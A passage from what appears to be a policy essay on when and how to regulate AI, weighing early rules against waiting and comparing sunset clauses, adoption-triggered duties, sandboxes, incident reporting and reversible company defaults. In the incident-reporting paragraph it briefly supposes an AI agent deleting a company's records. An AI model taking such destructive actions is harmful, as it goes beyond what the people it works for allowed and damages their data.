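Acting early and waiting can each be right, depending on the harm. A publisher can identify an AI company that copied its work and sue for damages the company can afford. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application, and a chatbot's slow effect on a teenager is hard to separate from everything else in the teenager's life. Liability is a reasonable substitute for an early rule in the publisher's case but a poor one in the other two.

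### Early rules can lock in too

The models above mostly assume that a regulator can relax a restriction once the technology proves safe. In practice, a rule becomes harder to change as companies invest in complying with it, officials build careers on it, and competitors design products around it. This happened with Section 230, the American law on websites' liability. Even CFG warns that the AI Act may be premature and could commit institutions to a path that doesn't match how AI develops.

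The best argument against waiting is that having no rule also creates lock-in. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between regulators, who are learning what to do, and an industry that is gaining political strength. By the time regulators know which rule they want, the industry may be able to block it. The crypto industry, for example, became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Companies that enter a market early can also lobby for standards that suit their own technology, which pushes later entrants to copy it.

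Nuclear power shows how early choices made for unrelated reasons can persist. Gans recounts that the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, although heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. Private companies followed the Navy, and other designs fell behind.

If Callander is right about the race, a rule that is too strict will be easier to correct than one that is too weak, because the industry is getting stronger and will push increasingly hard for looser rules but not for tighter ones. The EU's quick postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which companies wanted, fits this pattern. But large companies may come to like a strict rule that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and then both the rule and the companies' position become hard to change.

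Callander proposes deciding who regulates AI separately from what the rules require. A legislature can give an agency authority over AI now and leave the details until more is known. The agency would still have to resist pressure from the companies it oversees, and Callander suggests that a new agency created for AI would be harder for them to capture.

Reuel and Undheim go further and propose binding minimum standards that regulators revise as they learn. They acknowledge that constant revision can leave companies unsure what the law requires and give lobbyists more chances to influence it. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) accepts some legal uncertainty for a limited time while regulators and companies work out what a requirement means, but not as an excuse for vague rules.

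### Instruments that keep options open

Gans's example also shows the value of keeping adoption reversible. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the best policy is worth 0.73 if people can undo adoption and 0.28 if they can't. The difference of 0.45 is nearly half the benefit from a full period of use. An early rule that only keeps switching easy can therefore be worthwhile without slowing adoption. It could require companies to let users export their data, or employers to keep staff who can do the work without AI.

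**Sunset clauses** make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. They are useful when there is little time to set rules, because a legislature can act before it knows much and must reconsider the law later. The expiry date should fall after new evidence is due. For AI companions, a third comparable survey of children is due in 2028 at the earliest, so a law expiring in 2027 would force lawmakers to decide again knowing little more than they do now. The risk is that the industry will be stronger by the expiry date and will only need to prevent a renewal vote for the law to lapse.

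**Duties triggered at an adoption threshold** suit a long window, or a practice that may never become common. Lawmakers do the slow work in advance, and nobody has to comply unless use reaches the threshold. The trigger has to be below the level where the practice locks in. Suppose agents in large firms lock in at 80 percent adoption, adoption follows the faster curve from the last section, and firms need six months to prepare. The countdown to the duty should then start at 74 percent. If the only survey is yearly, the latest reading can be almost a year old, so the trigger should be about 59 percent.

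A trigger also needs a reliable measure. If a law had set one at 15 percent of American firms using AI, the Census Bureau would have set it off in November 2025 by changing its survey question. Companies can avoid a trigger by staying just below its threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Reuel and Undheim point out that developers could train several smaller models instead. Companies would find it harder to hide how many people use a product.

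Sandboxes let companies try products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with temporary relief from certain rules. Britain's financial regulator created the first, and more than 50 regulators have followed, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. The AI Act requires at least one in each EU member state (*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, 2025). The OECD considers sandboxes most useful where the rules are uncertain, the potential for innovation is high, and live testing can reveal what a consultation can't (*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2025). ADAPT Centre (2025) argues that one sandbox can't cover the AI Act's many uncertainties, and that authorities should open and close several as needed.

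A voluntary sandbox suits cases where regulators have a long time to set rules, because the practice keeps spreading outside the sandbox while they study the results. When time is short, a regulator needs the power to require a test and withhold approval, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' policy. Even then, a small trial could miss harms that appear only with widespread use, such as a change in how employers hire once most applicants use AI.

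**Incident reporting** requires companies to tell regulators when an AI system causes serious harm. It doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI, so it is worth starting early however long there is to set rules. It also helps people learn from use, which Gans's model relies on. It works best for sudden, visible failures, such as an agent deleting a company's records. It will miss harms that nobody recognizes as an incident, such as a gradual loss of skill or growing loneliness.

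**Reversible defaults** are settings that a company chooses and can change for everyone, such as a limit on how long a child can talk to a companion. Companies can change them quickly, so they may be the only tool left when a law would come too late. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and a company can run one by giving two groups of users different settings. A regulator could ask for the results and require the better setting, so that the company can't drop it later.

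| Instrument | Suits a short window? | Suits a long window? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with a sunset clause | Yes, if legislators can pass it in time | Less needed, because they can wait for evidence | A strong industry can let it expire |
| Duty triggered by adoption | Only if the law already exists | Yes | Depends on a stable measure of use |
| Voluntary sandbox | No | Yes | The practice spreads outside it |
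| Required test before release | Yes, if the regulator already has the power | Yes, for products with high expected harm | Misses harms that appear only at scale |
| Incident reporting | Yes, alongside a stronger rule | Yes, as an early step | Misses slow or hidden harms |
| Company default | Yes | Yes, as an experiment | The company can reverse it |

For AI companions, a regulator with little time to act could ask companies for protective default settings now, collect reports of serious harm, and start work on a law with an expiry date. For AI agents in smaller firms, where adoption hasn't measurably grown, a regulator could use sandboxes and a duty that takes effect only once adoption reaches a set level. These measures would impose little burden if agents never become common.

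Few of these instruments help once a company has published a dangerous model's weights. Requiring a test before release is the best option for models whose weights will be published, and the regulator needs that power before the first dangerous model is ready.
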